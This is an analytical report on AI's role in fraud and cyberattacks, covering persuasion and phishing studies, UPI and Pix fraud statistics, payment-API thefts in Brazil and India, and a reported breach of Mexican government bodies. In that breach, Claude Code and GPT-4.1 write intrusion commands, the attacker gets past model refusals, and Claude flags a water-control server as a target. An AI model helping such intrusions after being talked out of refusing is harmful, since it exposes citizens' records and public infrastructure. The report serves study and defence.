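The study's result about speed may be its most useful one for fraud. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A phone call imposes a similar limit because listeners can't take in speech that quickly. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about text scams than about digital arrest calls, where fear and a uniform on the screen probably persuade victims more than a long list of facts does.

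Participants also had great difficulty noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This is more worrying than the donation result, because a scammer needs people to believe false claims.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This decline is reassuring for political opinions but much less so for fraud, because a victim who recognizes the mistake the next day has already paid.

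Participants in the study were deciding whether to give a small windfall, not their own savings, to a real charity for children's welfare. People who would do that may still refuse to send a stranger a month's wages. The participants had also signed up for paid research and stayed in a conversation for about ten minutes, which a scammer cannot count on. The study shows that current models can match or beat skilled people at the conversational part of a text scam, but its results cannot be used to predict how many people would lose money.

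### A phishing trial with older people

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received between one and three messages. Twelve of them, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link.

The researchers describe these people as "compromised", but they had only opened a web page that explained the study. They did not give away any passwords or money. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 18 per cent. Across all 268 emails, the click rate was 4.5 per cent.

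The trial shows that AI-written phishing emails, which cost almost nothing per message, work on some older people. It had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made the phishing more effective. The rate may be an underestimate, because participants knew they were in a study about emails and received several within days, which gave them reason to be careful.

One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

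### Fraud totals for UPI and Pix

These experiments cannot measure how much real fraud involves AI, but national statistics might. In *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), India's Ministry of Finance gave parliament the following totals for fraud on UPI.

| Financial year (April to March) | Reported frauds | Amount (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 407,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 2022–23 | 725,000 | 5.7 billion |
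| 2023–24 | 1,342,000 | 10.9 billion |
| 2024–25 | 1,264,000 | 9.8 billion |
| 2025–26, to November | 1,064,000 | 8.1 billion |

Reports dipped in 2024–25 and then rose to about 133,000 a month, but they remain rare compared with the number of payments. UPI handled about 242 billion payments worth 314 trillion rupees in 2025–26, according to News On AIR's *Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June* (2026). If use was spread evenly over the year, criminals succeeded in roughly one payment in 150,000 and took about 4 rupees in every 100,000.

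The ministry's table records the number and amount of frauds, but not whether criminals used AI. The reply mentions AI only in the software that helps banks decline suspicious payments. Other official series don't record criminals' use of AI either. A later reply reproduced by TaxGuru divides fraud by payment method, such as UPI, credit card or internet banking. The monthly table in the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators* gives the number, value and rate of frauds.

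These totals also measure different things. Indians reported losing about 23 times as much to cyber fraud in 2024 as the ministry recorded for UPI fraud in 2024–25. Victims lose money through many channels besides UPI. Some banks also may not count a payment as fraud if the customer approved it, in which case the UPI figures would miss many of the scams where conversational AI could help scammers most.

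According to the Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), Indian banks reported 144,855 card and internet frauds in 2024–25 and only 5,997 a year later. UPI fraud was rising at the time, so the 96 per cent fall looks more like a change in what banks report than a collapse in crime. Such reporting changes can make the series a misleading measure of AI's effect on fraud.

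There appears to be no readily available official total for Pix fraud comparable to India's yearly figures for UPI. InfoMoney's *Cibercrime provoca perdas de até R$ 57,8 bilhões no PIB brasileiro* (2026) reported in December an estimate that cybercrime costs Brazil up to 57.8 billion reais in lost economic output, and that digital scams had cut consumer spending by 16.2 billion reais in 12 months. These estimates cover damage to the whole economy, so they do not measure the amount stolen through Pix, and they do not show what share involved AI.

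### Where the 42.5 per cent came from

Dourado (2026), writing for Brazilian readers in August, reported in *Fatia dos deepfakes em fraudes sobe de 0,1% para 6,5%* that AI appeared in 42.5 per cent of financial fraud "in the country" and that the share of fraud involving deepfakes had risen from 0.1 to 6.5 per cent. The article attributed the data to Febraban Tech, a conference of Brazil's banking federation.

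All three numbers come from *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud*, a 2024 report by Signicat, a company that sells identity checks. The report drew on an online survey of 1,206 people who make decisions about fraud at banks, insurers, payment companies and financial technology firms in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On average, they estimated that 42.5 per cent of the fraud attempts they detected used AI. The other two numbers, 0.1 and 6.5 per cent, came from Signicat's own detection of deepfakes over three years.

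The August claims about Brazil almost certainly repeat figures from Signicat's survey, which did not include Brazil. Independent Brazilian data from two years later would be very unlikely to match all three figures to the decimal point.

In an October 2024 press release, Signicat (2024) stated that AI-driven fraud "now constitutes 42.5% of all detected fraud attempts", but the report had presented this figure as the average of respondents' estimates. By August 2026, the figure was being cited as a fact about a different country, Brazil.

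The figure is weak even as an estimate for Europe in 2024, because the respondents had a limited grasp of AI-based fraud methods and were poorly placed to say how often criminals used them. Only about a third said they had heard of deepfake impersonation, and a similar share had heard of AI-forged identity documents. About three-quarters agreed that deepfakes were a common way to commit identity fraud, but about three-quarters also agreed that they would never be convincing enough to fool financial institutions. Signicat itself called this a conflicted picture.

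The deepfake figures have a better basis, because Signicat counted cases its own systems detected. But they count attempts, many of them unsuccessful, against one company's customers, and a better detector would find more deepfakes even if criminals made no more of them. The report's figures are also inconsistent. It says the share rose by 2,137 per cent over three years to 6.5 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 0.3 per cent, three times the 0.1 per cent it gives elsewhere.

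Other companies report quite different shares because they calculate them from different totals. Entrust (2025) found that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts, a category that excludes stolen passwords and phishing emails, so this figure and the 6.5 per cent could both be correct. Neither company's figure is a share of the money stolen from bank accounts.

### What a better estimate would need

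Complaints seldom contain enough information for an official count of fraud that involves AI. Rosso (2026), in *PF faz operação contra anúncios falsos com imagem do governo federal*, reports that Brazil's Federal Police carried out warrants in four states in July 2026 over 1,770 fraudulent adverts that imitated official government pages. A criminal could make such an advert with an image generator or by copying the real page. The victim's complaint would look the same either way, so if the complaint form asked about AI, most answers would be guesses.

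AI companies can see more than victims can, but they would also struggle to count the scams that involve AI. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters on 250 generated romance-scam conversations. The filters correctly identified none of them, because the individual messages were friendly and harmless. Investigators who seize scammers' computers can more easily tell whether AI was used. A careful study of a random sample of these cases could produce a defensible estimate of the share of fraud that involves AI, at least for the groups that police catch.

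Such a study would also have to define what counts as involving AI. If using AI to translate a greeting is enough, the share among groups like those Gressel and colleagues studied may already be far above 42.5 per cent. If AI counts only when the theft would have failed without it, the share could be very small. No published figure for UPI or Pix measures the share under that stricter definition.

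## The AI-assisted breach of Mexican government registers

The Mexican case offers much better evidence of AI use than most fraud complaints do, because the attacker left conversations with AI models exposed online. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, found them. Gambit says the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into at least nine public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, and copied about 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have both dismissed the claim.

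Gambit announced its findings in late February 2026 and published a technical report, *A Single Operator, Two AI Platforms, Nine Government Agencies*, on 10 April. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the start-up released its findings at the same time as it announced that it had raised $61 million from investors. It therefore stood to benefit from a dramatic case, though other security companies have since examined parts of the evidence.

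### How the attacker used two models

The security company SOCRadar summarised the technical report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). The summary dates the attacker's preparations to November 2025 and the first major intrusion to late December. The attacker used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run commands on a computer, for the intrusions. Claude Code generated about three-quarters of the commands that ran remotely on government machines.

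The attacker's software gathered technical information from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and passed it to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on what it found. The attacker then gave those reports to Claude to help plan the next steps.

Over 34 sessions, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or about five commands per prompt, so a person was still directing the work fairly closely. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, which draws on records from the attackers' own server, similarly reports that they used Claude mainly as an assistant, watched what it did, and interrupted when it went off course. The models sometimes refused, but the attackers overcame the refusals, and in one case were running code on a live government server about 40 minutes after a refusal.

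### The reported losses

The table gives SOCRadar's figures for each body, which come from Gambit, beside the body's public response. Most of the responses appeared in Claims Journal. The tax authority had not yet commented when Claims Journal published, so its denial comes from SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*, which cites the news site Cybernews.

| Public body | What the attacker reportedly took or reached | Public response |
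|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory records | Dismissed the report |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records and thousands of staff credentials | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic-violence victims | Denied a breach |
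| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Had identified no breach |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records and 2,000 user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | 8,500 procurement and bidding records | No immediate comment |
| State of Tamaulipas | The system that manages staff accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | None reported |

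The largest figure, 195 million, is a count of taxpayer records and exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes the records as covering "individuals and entities", so companies account for some of the excess. Dead taxpayers and duplicates may account for more.

The number of civil records is less certain. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's report as listing "295 civil records", while the same sentence counts vehicle and property records in the millions. The word "million" is probably missing, but even 295 million would not match SOCRadar's figure of 220 million.

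Accounts also differ on how many bodies the attacker entered. Claims Journal named eight in February, and SOCRadar's list adds the Mexico City health department. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* reports at least ten, including a financial institution. Trend Micro counts six, but only for the nine days from 27 December to 4 January, so its count is consistent with a total of nine by mid-February. The total also depends on what counts as a breach, which could range from access to one email server to the far more serious copying of a national tax register.

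The number of attackers matters more, because much of the alarm about the case comes from the idea that one person did the work of a team. Gambit's title says "a single operator", and SOCRadar repeats this. Live Science, describing the same research, refers to "a small group of individuals", and Trend Micro leaves open whether it was one person or several. Records of an AI account can show what was typed but not necessarily how many people typed it, because several people can share an account.

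### Why a stolen register matters for identity

A tax register contains much of the information that banks, employers and phone companies ask for to verify someone's identity. A thief with a whole national register could search it for suitable victims without the research that the Ahmedabad group allegedly had to do.

The data would also help callers running "digital arrest" scams, who are more convincing if they know a victim's tax number, address and car. Birth and marriage records add relatives' names, which some organisations still use in security questions, and dates of birth, which victims can't change after a leak.

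Gambit also says the attacker built a tool that looked up taxpayers in the tax authority's live systems, and used it to produce false tax certificates. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) states that the certificates contained real data but lacked a valid digital seal, which the attacker could not forge. A business that checked the seal would have rejected the certificates, but one that only looked at the document would probably have accepted it. Comparing the details with the tax authority's records would not have exposed the forgery, because the details were correct.

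According to Miranda, the attacker also used Claude to pursue biometrics and the private keys behind Mexico's official electronic signature. A stolen private key would be much worse than a stolen address, because the thief could sign documents as the key's owner and pass a cryptographic check. Miranda does not say that the attacker obtained any keys.

A large theft of face images also looks unlikely from the published figures. In February, Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Even if all of it were taxpayer records, each would be under 800 bytes, which is enough for a name, a number and an address but far too little for a photograph. The stolen data would help someone who needs personal details about a victim, but would do little to help them pass a face check.

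The public accounts describe records being copied but mention no changes to them, like the altered phone number in Ahmedabad. The stolen staff credentials could be more dangerous than the copied records, since someone with an official's login may be able to alter a register. The Uttar Pradesh group allegedly did this with copied operator credentials. Gambit told Claims Journal that the attacker had wanted as many government employees' identities as possible, but that it was unclear what, if anything, had been done with them.

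Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) calls the campaign financially motivated. That is plausible, but none of these accounts describes fraud committed with the stolen data or the false certificates.

### The denials and the companies' responses

The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. This does not quite contradict Gambit's account, because the institute could have missed an intrusion. Check Point Research found that the attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not the victims' defences, exposed every AI-assisted operation in its review. If that is typical, the institute's statement is weak evidence that no breach occurred.

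Jalisco's denial is harder to reconcile with Gambit's account. The state government said the intrusion affected only federal networks. Gambit says the attacker took patient records, reached 37 of the state's database servers and planted hidden software across 20 state agencies. One account must be badly wrong, and an independent examination of Jalisco's servers could probably show which.

The tax authority had denied a different breach claim before Gambit published anything. *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (Mexico Business News, 2025) reported on 30 December that the authority had found no breach of its mobile app for tax receipts, after someone offered 120,000 receipts for sale.

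In March, Valverde reported that Mexico's anti-corruption ministry had opened several inquiries into the breaches, partly to establish whether outsiders had broken in or staff credentials had been misused. The two may be hard to tell apart, because an outsider with a stolen password looks like an employee in the logs.

Anthropic's response is probably the best support for Gambit's claims. The company said it had investigated and disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and it acknowledged that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic can see its own records and had a strong reason to dispute the claims if they were false. However, its statement confirms only that Claude was misused and doesn't establish how many records were stolen.

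OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports that Gambit attributes to GPT-4.1. OpenAI said this in February, before the technical report came out, and may have been describing only the openly malicious requests. A request to summarise what a server does looks much like ordinary system administration, so the model may have been less likely to refuse it.

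Trend Micro's work strengthens Gambit's account because Trend Micro found the attackers' exposed server during its own investigation and says the details match Gambit's exactly. It also concluded that data theft succeeded in some cases. However, both companies rely on material the attackers left behind. This material is good evidence of what the attackers did but weaker evidence of how much they stole, because a file listing may include data that nobody managed to download. For example, one estimate is that the attackers could have reached tens of millions of voter records, but they reportedly took 13,800.

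### Old software and weak passwords

According to SOCRadar, the operation used 20 tailored attacks on 20 flaws already listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so the attacker did not need to discover new ones. Some systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Staff had reused passwords, and Michoacán reportedly stored passwords for 2,000 accounts as readable text.

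Similar weaknesses appeared in a separate leak of Mexican government data in January 2026. According to a document published by TV Azteca, the government's digital agency acknowledged that part of the access came through valid usernames and passwords. The document also lists outdated equipment, including some systems more than 20 years old, and poor maintenance by private contractors as causes.

Attackers had been breaking into Mexican public bodies for years. CloudSEK lists a series of breaches that one hacking group claimed in 2024, including one at Mexico City's judiciary, where the group published the details of more than 162,000 users. CloudSEK considers this leak one of those that outsiders could verify. The group boasted that getting in had taken 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched. CloudSEK does not mention AI in any of these breaches.

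Insiders are another old problem. Valverde notes that a leak in September 2025 affected nearly 20 million pensioners of Mexico's social security institute, which blamed someone with internal access. A Mexican security firm quoted in the same article says insiders account for about 70 per cent of breaches in government institutions. The firm counts careless employees and former staff whose logins still work as insiders, so the figure partly reflects bad password management.

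### What AI added

Many of these systems were so weak that a skilled person could probably have broken into several of them without AI, but breaching nine bodies in about seven weeks would probably have been much harder for one person. The clearest gain from AI was speed. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, most of them scripts written by AI. It found that the techniques were already public, but that Claude had cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours.

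GPT-4.1's contribution may have been just as important. An intruder who reaches hundreds of unfamiliar servers has to work out which ones matter, which is slow, dull work. If an analyst spent half an hour on each of the 2,597 reports, the job would take about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months full-time. A human intruder would have skimmed or skipped most of the material, so the actual time saved was smaller. The public accounts also omit how many of the reports were accurate and how many the attacker used.

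AI's effect on the skill required is harder to judge. Miranda describes the attacker as having intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity and advanced knowledge of AI tools, and cites a vaguely worded request for software as a sign of limited technical ability. SOCRadar says the attacker asked the models to explain unfamiliar systems. But the attacker spent November preparing and so was not a beginner, and even an expert may not bother to word a request precisely if a vague one works.

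The attack on the water utility is the best example of AI supplying knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked. While exploring the office network, Claude identified a server that connected this network to the equipment running the water and drainage system, and classified it as an important target. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been looking for such equipment or understood it. Claude then tried and failed to get in by guessing passwords, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

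SOCRadar credits up-to-date software, good maintenance and careful handling of passwords for the utility's resistance. These defences limited the intrusion but did not prevent it, and Dragos still calls the compromise of the utility's office network significant. Trend Micro reports that the attackers failed at other targets too, because the AI agent could find no way further into a well-configured network. The attacker could get only as far as the systems' weaknesses allowed, and AI mainly increased his speed and the number of systems he could try.

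### Later campaigns

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an April 2026 intrusion at a transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. After repeatedly failing to copy sensitive files, the attackers tried one corrected script after another until they found a workaround. Unit 42 considers this trial and error typical of AI-generated code, but programmers also worked that way before AI. Unit 42 found stronger evidence of AI use on one of the attackers' servers, which had a chat interface for AI models.

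Unit 42 identifies this campaign as the one CloudSEK had documented. It also discusses Gambit's report, but does not say outright that the same attacker was responsible for the breach described there. CloudSEK attributes the campaign with medium confidence to the hacking group behind the 2024 claims. It sees strong overlaps with the breach Gambit described, but notes that nobody had attributed that breach to the group. The attackers in Gambit's case therefore remain unidentified.

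In Brazil, Trend Micro and Unit 42 each found a campaign against financial organisations that seemed to use AI in similar ways. Trend Micro thinks the attackers in Brazil speak Portuguese, whereas those behind the Mexican breach used Spanish, and it treats them as separate groups. If so, at least two groups in Latin America arrived at much the same method within a few months. The Brazilian campaign targeted financial data, and banks also have to worry about automated attacks on the connections that carry their payments.

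In nearly all these cases, researchers learned about the AI because the attackers had left a server open to the public. More careful attackers would not appear in the evidence, so the known cases may understate how often criminals use AI agents, and they probably understate how competent those criminals are.

### How well AI agents carry out intrusions

Real campaigns give a rough idea of how often AI agents succeed. In November 2025 Anthropic said suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets around the world and had broken into a few. In February 2026 Amazon researchers reported that a small group with widely available AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal. These results are not comparable, since a firewall with a weak password is far easier to break into than a chosen company or ministry.

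Dragos, which investigates attacks on industrial sites, said it had not yet seen AI agents break into and disrupt infrastructure on their own. It also found that AI models had given attackers no new techniques against industrial equipment. Both findings are based on models that attackers were using in early 2026, and newer models are considerably stronger.

Controlled tests can measure AI models' hacking ability more precisely, and one shows how fast it has grown. According to Check Point Research, Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models in February 2026, produced two working attacks. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected users by April, produced 181. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the test covers only one part of an intrusion. An agent that can attack a browser may still fail to navigate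 a government network or avoid detection.

The result matters most for organisations with good defences. The attacker in the Mexican breach relied on flaws for which fixes generally existed, so an agency could have protected itself by keeping its software up to date. Updates protect less well if a model can find flaws nobody knew about, as Mythos did in software that experts had studied for decades. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix such flaws first, but the fixes help only if they are installed in time. Check Point Research describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement, before anyone had published a working example. Few public bodies install updates that quickly, and those with unsupported systems may have no update to install.

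## The 2025 theft through Brazil's Pix and India's warning about AI agents

An attacker who gains access to a financial company's payment systems can take money without deceiving a customer or passing a face check. Thieves did this in Brazil on 30 June 2025, and the case became public in early July. In November 2026, Indian agencies said that attackers were using AI agents for similar thefts.

### How smaller firms connect to instant payments

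Large banks usually connect directly to a country's payment network. A small lender may not be able to afford the equipment and staff, so it pays an intermediary to connect it. In Brazil, technology companies approved by the central bank carry messages between smaller institutions and the central bank's network. In India, payment firms work through a sponsor bank, and other businesses send their payments through those firms.

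The companies' software exchanges instructions through application programming interfaces (APIs). A lender can therefore pay out 500 approved loans at once, without an employee typing each transfer. Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) explains that the business's software attaches a secret code, called an API key, to every instruction. The payment firm then carries out the instruction without asking for a one-time passcode.

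An API key has the same weakness as a passcode. It shows that the sender has the key, but not that anyone at the business wanted the payment. Businesses keep the keys on their own servers, so a thief who breaks into a server can copy the keys and send instructions that the payment firm may be unable to tell from real ones.

Unusual activity is also harder to spot than in a personal account, because a lender pays large sums to new accounts every day.

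*CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (IANS, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, warned on 20 November that attackers were changing the business records or approvals behind a payment. A thief who replaces a supplier's account number in the records doesn't need to forge a payment instruction, because the company's own software will pay the thief and every later check will pass.

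### The theft through C&M Software

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian institutions to Pix and the central bank's other payment systems. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used its connection to transfer money out of several clients' accounts at the central bank. Institutions use these accounts to settle payments with one another, so the immediate loss fell on the institutions rather than their depositors. BMP, which provides banking services to other companies, had the largest known loss, 541 million reais (about $100 million). It said none of its customers had lost money.

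Early press estimates of the amount stolen ranged from about 800 million reais to more than a billion. Brazil's Federal Police later put it at more than 813 million.

São Paulo police arrested an IT employee of C&M on 3 July. They said he had admitted selling his login for 5,000 reais and taking another 10,000 to help the thieves operate inside the system. C&M blamed the theft on criminals who had manipulated someone into sharing credentials, and said its technology had not failed. That defence is only partly convincing because, if the police are right, one employee's access contributed greatly to the theft of several institutions' money, which is a weakness in the company's controls.

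Police froze 270 million reais in an account that had received some of the stolen money. The thieves also converted part of the stolen money into cryptocurrency, which an independent investigator known as ZachXBT estimated at $30 million to $40 million. In October 2025 the Federal Police announced court orders to block up to 640 million reais of suspects' assets, but this limit does not show how much the authorities recovered.

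No one has established that AI was used in the theft. According to police, the thieves needed a bribed employee, knowledge of the payment system and accounts to receive the money.

### Brazil's new rules for connecting firms

The central bank cut C&M off from its systems on 2 July. A day later it let the company resume some operations during the daytime on business days, for clients that agreed and had stronger fraud monitoring. It also suspended from Pix several payment firms that it suspected of receiving stolen money.

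Eight weeks later, thieves attacked another connecting company, Sinqia. Its parent company reported about 710 million reais in unauthorised transactions and said the attackers had used stolen logins belonging to IT suppliers.

On 5 September the central bank announced stricter rules. It capped each transfer at 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through companies such as C&M, and for payment firms it had not yet authorised. The bank could lift the cap for an institution once it and its connecting company met new security requirements. The bank also required connecting companies to have at least 15 million reais in capital, and moved the deadline for unauthorised payment firms to apply for a licence from December 2029 to May 2026.

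The capital requirement may keep out badly run companies, but 15 million reais is less than 3 per cent of what BMP alone lost. The cap on transfers should do more, because stealing 541 million reais in payments of 15,000 would take about 36,000 transfers, which should be much easier to notice than a few very large ones. The central bank said 99 per cent of businesses' transfers were already below the cap.

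Automation weakens a cap on the size of each payment. A person could not send 36,000 payments in a night, but a simple program sending ten a second would finish in an hour. The cap therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total amount sent.

### What the Indian agencies have warned of

In December 2026 CERT-In and the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, I4C, warned banks, lenders and financial technology companies about attacks on payment APIs. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents raise alarm over country’s banking security* (2026), I4C said attackers may be able to use automation to start large volumes of unauthorised payments within seconds. An I4C source told the newspaper that AI agents could find weaknesses and co-ordinate several tasks with little human help. The article does not describe any actual theft of this kind.

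The two agencies had made a stronger claim in an earlier joint advisory, issued in November, which said that attacks on financial companies "are being carried out" with the help of AI agents and that individual cases involved tens of millions of rupees. Ranjan (2026), in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, describes the stages of the attacks. The attackers get in through outdated software or badly configured servers, sometimes using a customer complaints system. They then send money through the payment interfaces to mule accounts at several banks, and delete records to hinder investigators.

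CERT-In calls the campaign "Crafty Falcon". Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports that CERT-In first warned about the campaign on 9 October and that its targets included digital lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges. Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that CERT-In found the attackers using publicly available AI tools that write scripts for each target and carry out much of an attack with little supervision. Some victims had tried to fix their systems after earlier warnings, but attackers returned where the repairs were incomplete.

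Bishnu J writes in *India's cyber agency flags payment fraud across financial services* that at least two of the tools have links to China. This is weak evidence about who the attackers are, because anyone can use a public tool.

CERT-In receives reports from the companies attacked, so it is much better placed to recognise AI tools than most fraud victims are. But the press accounts contain no logs or other technical evidence that would let outsiders judge how much the agents did by themselves.

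### The documented thefts

Indian companies and police have reported several thefts of this kind. In the two company cases, the amounts stolen are well documented, but the role of AI is not.

| Theft | Reported loss (rupees) | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender | 78 million | None mentioned |
| Niyogin, a financial technology company | 52 million | None mentioned |
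| 12 finance companies in and around Delhi, over three months | More than 650 million | Police sources mention AI hacking tools |

The theft from Spandana took place on Sunday, 1 November, according to Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* (2026). CERT-In has said the Crafty Falcon attackers favour weekends and holidays. Prokerala's article on the campaign lists Spandana among recently attacked lenders, but does not report that CERT-In had linked the theft to the campaign.

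Someone used Niyogin's online portal at a bank to make 21 unauthorised payments to accounts at nine other banks. A person could have entered that many payments by hand. Apraj reports in *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm's Network* that the company discovered them while reconciling its accounts.

The Delhi figures come from police sources quoted in Jagran's *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां*, a Hindi newspaper report. The sources also said finance companies across India had filed more than 150 complaints in the same three months, with losses of over 3 billion rupees. Those losses are about a third of the 9.8 billion rupees the finance ministry recorded for all UPI fraud in 2024–25.

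Police told the newspaper that malicious software typically sat in a lender's system for seven or eight days, collecting details of loans the lender had approved but not yet paid. The thieves then sent a false instruction to release a loan, with a mule account in place of the borrower's. Even if the final payments took seconds, the lender had about a week to find the intruder.

### Tighter checks on Indian payment firms

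In November 2026 sponsor banks told the payment firms they work with to look more closely at new merchants and at the accounts that receive payouts, according to Business Standard, which cited industry sources and an email from one bank. They also wanted the firms to restrict "straight-through processing", in which a business's payments go out automatically without anyone verifying each one. The email cited fraud-related developments at a large payment aggregator that the newspaper could not identify.

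The request came at the busiest time of the year. UPI handled 975 million payments on 7 November, the day before Diwali, so false payments were harder to spot among the real ones.

Payment firms have also begun replacing API keys more often, so that stolen copies stop working. This helps if the thief has left, but an intruder who is still on the server can copy the new key too. Firms can also accept instructions only from approved internet addresses, but this is reliable only if nobody else can use those addresses. In the Delhi thefts, according to Jagran, the attackers opened accounts with the same commercial cloud services that the lenders used, so their instructions came from addresses the lenders already trusted.

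Checking the recipient is more promising. Webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the measures in the joint November advisory include verifying each recipient's name and account and blocking payment until every earlier approval is complete. A lender that compared the account in the payment instruction with the one in the borrower's original application would have caught the Delhi swap that police described. But this works only if the application is stored where attackers cannot change it, since CERT-In has warned that they also alter the records.

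The agencies also recommended limits on single payments and daily totals, and simulated attacks at machine speed to measure how quickly a company's staff and controls respond. These exercises could show whether an alarm still helps if an employee needs ten minutes to read it.

All these checks slow payments down or cost money. A worker waiting for wages or a borrower waiting for an emergency loan benefits from automatic processing without manual review, and a small payment firm may not have staff to review payouts at night. The banks' request may still be reasonable for first payments to new accounts, where a mistake is most likely to be expensive.

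The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sent an advisory about the problem to banks on 27 April and another to payment operators outside banking on 1 June, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026). In early November, the Reserve Bank issued a single set of security rules for those operators, including the organisation that runs UPI.

### What AI agents change

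AI agents probably help attackers most in finding a way in. CERT-In (2026) concluded in May that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, which fits the evidence from the Mexican intrusion. In its 20 November advisory, it added that several agents can work on different parts of an intrusion at once. A group could then examine many small lenders in the time it once spent on one. The 150 complaints in three months are consistent with this, but a flaw in widely used software and ordinary scripts could also explain them.

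Attackers may also not need to bribe an insider if an AI agent can find an unpatched server. Recruiting an employee takes time and creates a witness, and São Paulo police arrested the C&M employee within days. Avoiding the bribe would save little money, since the employee allegedly received less than 0.003 per cent of what BMP lost. Attackers could also target companies too small to justify recruiting an insider.

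AI helps much less with sending the payments, even though the December alert concentrated on this stage. Payout systems are built to send thousands of transfers quickly, and anyone with a working key can use them with a short program. An agent might adapt better than such a program when a bank declines a payment. Prokerala reports that the Crafty Falcon attackers try small transactions before large ones, but thieves with stolen cards did that long before AI.

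An attack's speed still matters when the company is monitoring for theft. Spandana spotted its theft the same day and immediately stopped the affected services, according to Prokerala's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026). Faster payments might have let the thieves take more before staff intervened. Niyogin found its theft only when it reconciled its accounts, so a faster attack there might have made no difference.

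Software can split stolen money and pass it on within seconds, but someone has to supply the accounts it moves through. The Spandana thieves used 82 accounts, with an average of about 950,000 rupees in each. At that average, the 3 billion rupees reported stolen across India would have required more than 3,000 accounts if none were reused.

In July 2026 Delhi police said they had broken up a group that supplied company bank accounts to fraudsters, and had arrested a bank branch manager and others. Prokerala's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026) reports that police recovered 248 complete account kits and suspected bank staff of helping to bypass identity checks. The group had allegedly handled more than 700 million rupees over three or four years, only slightly more than the 12 Delhi companies lost in three months.

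Police have had the most success against mule accounts. All 20 people arrested over the Delhi thefts are accused of creating or supplying these accounts, and police froze 180 million of the 650 million rupees before anyone could withdraw it or convert it into cryptocurrency. The reported arrests do not include anyone accused of running the AI tools.

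## Data-sharing consent and payments made by AI agents

According to police, the Delhi lenders lost money because software carried out payment instructions that nobody at the lenders had approved. India's consent system for financial data requires customers to approve any sharing of their records, and new services that let an AI agent pay on a user's behalf also require the user's approval. Attackers can still trick a customer into giving a valid approval or trick an agent into misusing one.

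### How a lender gets a customer's bank records

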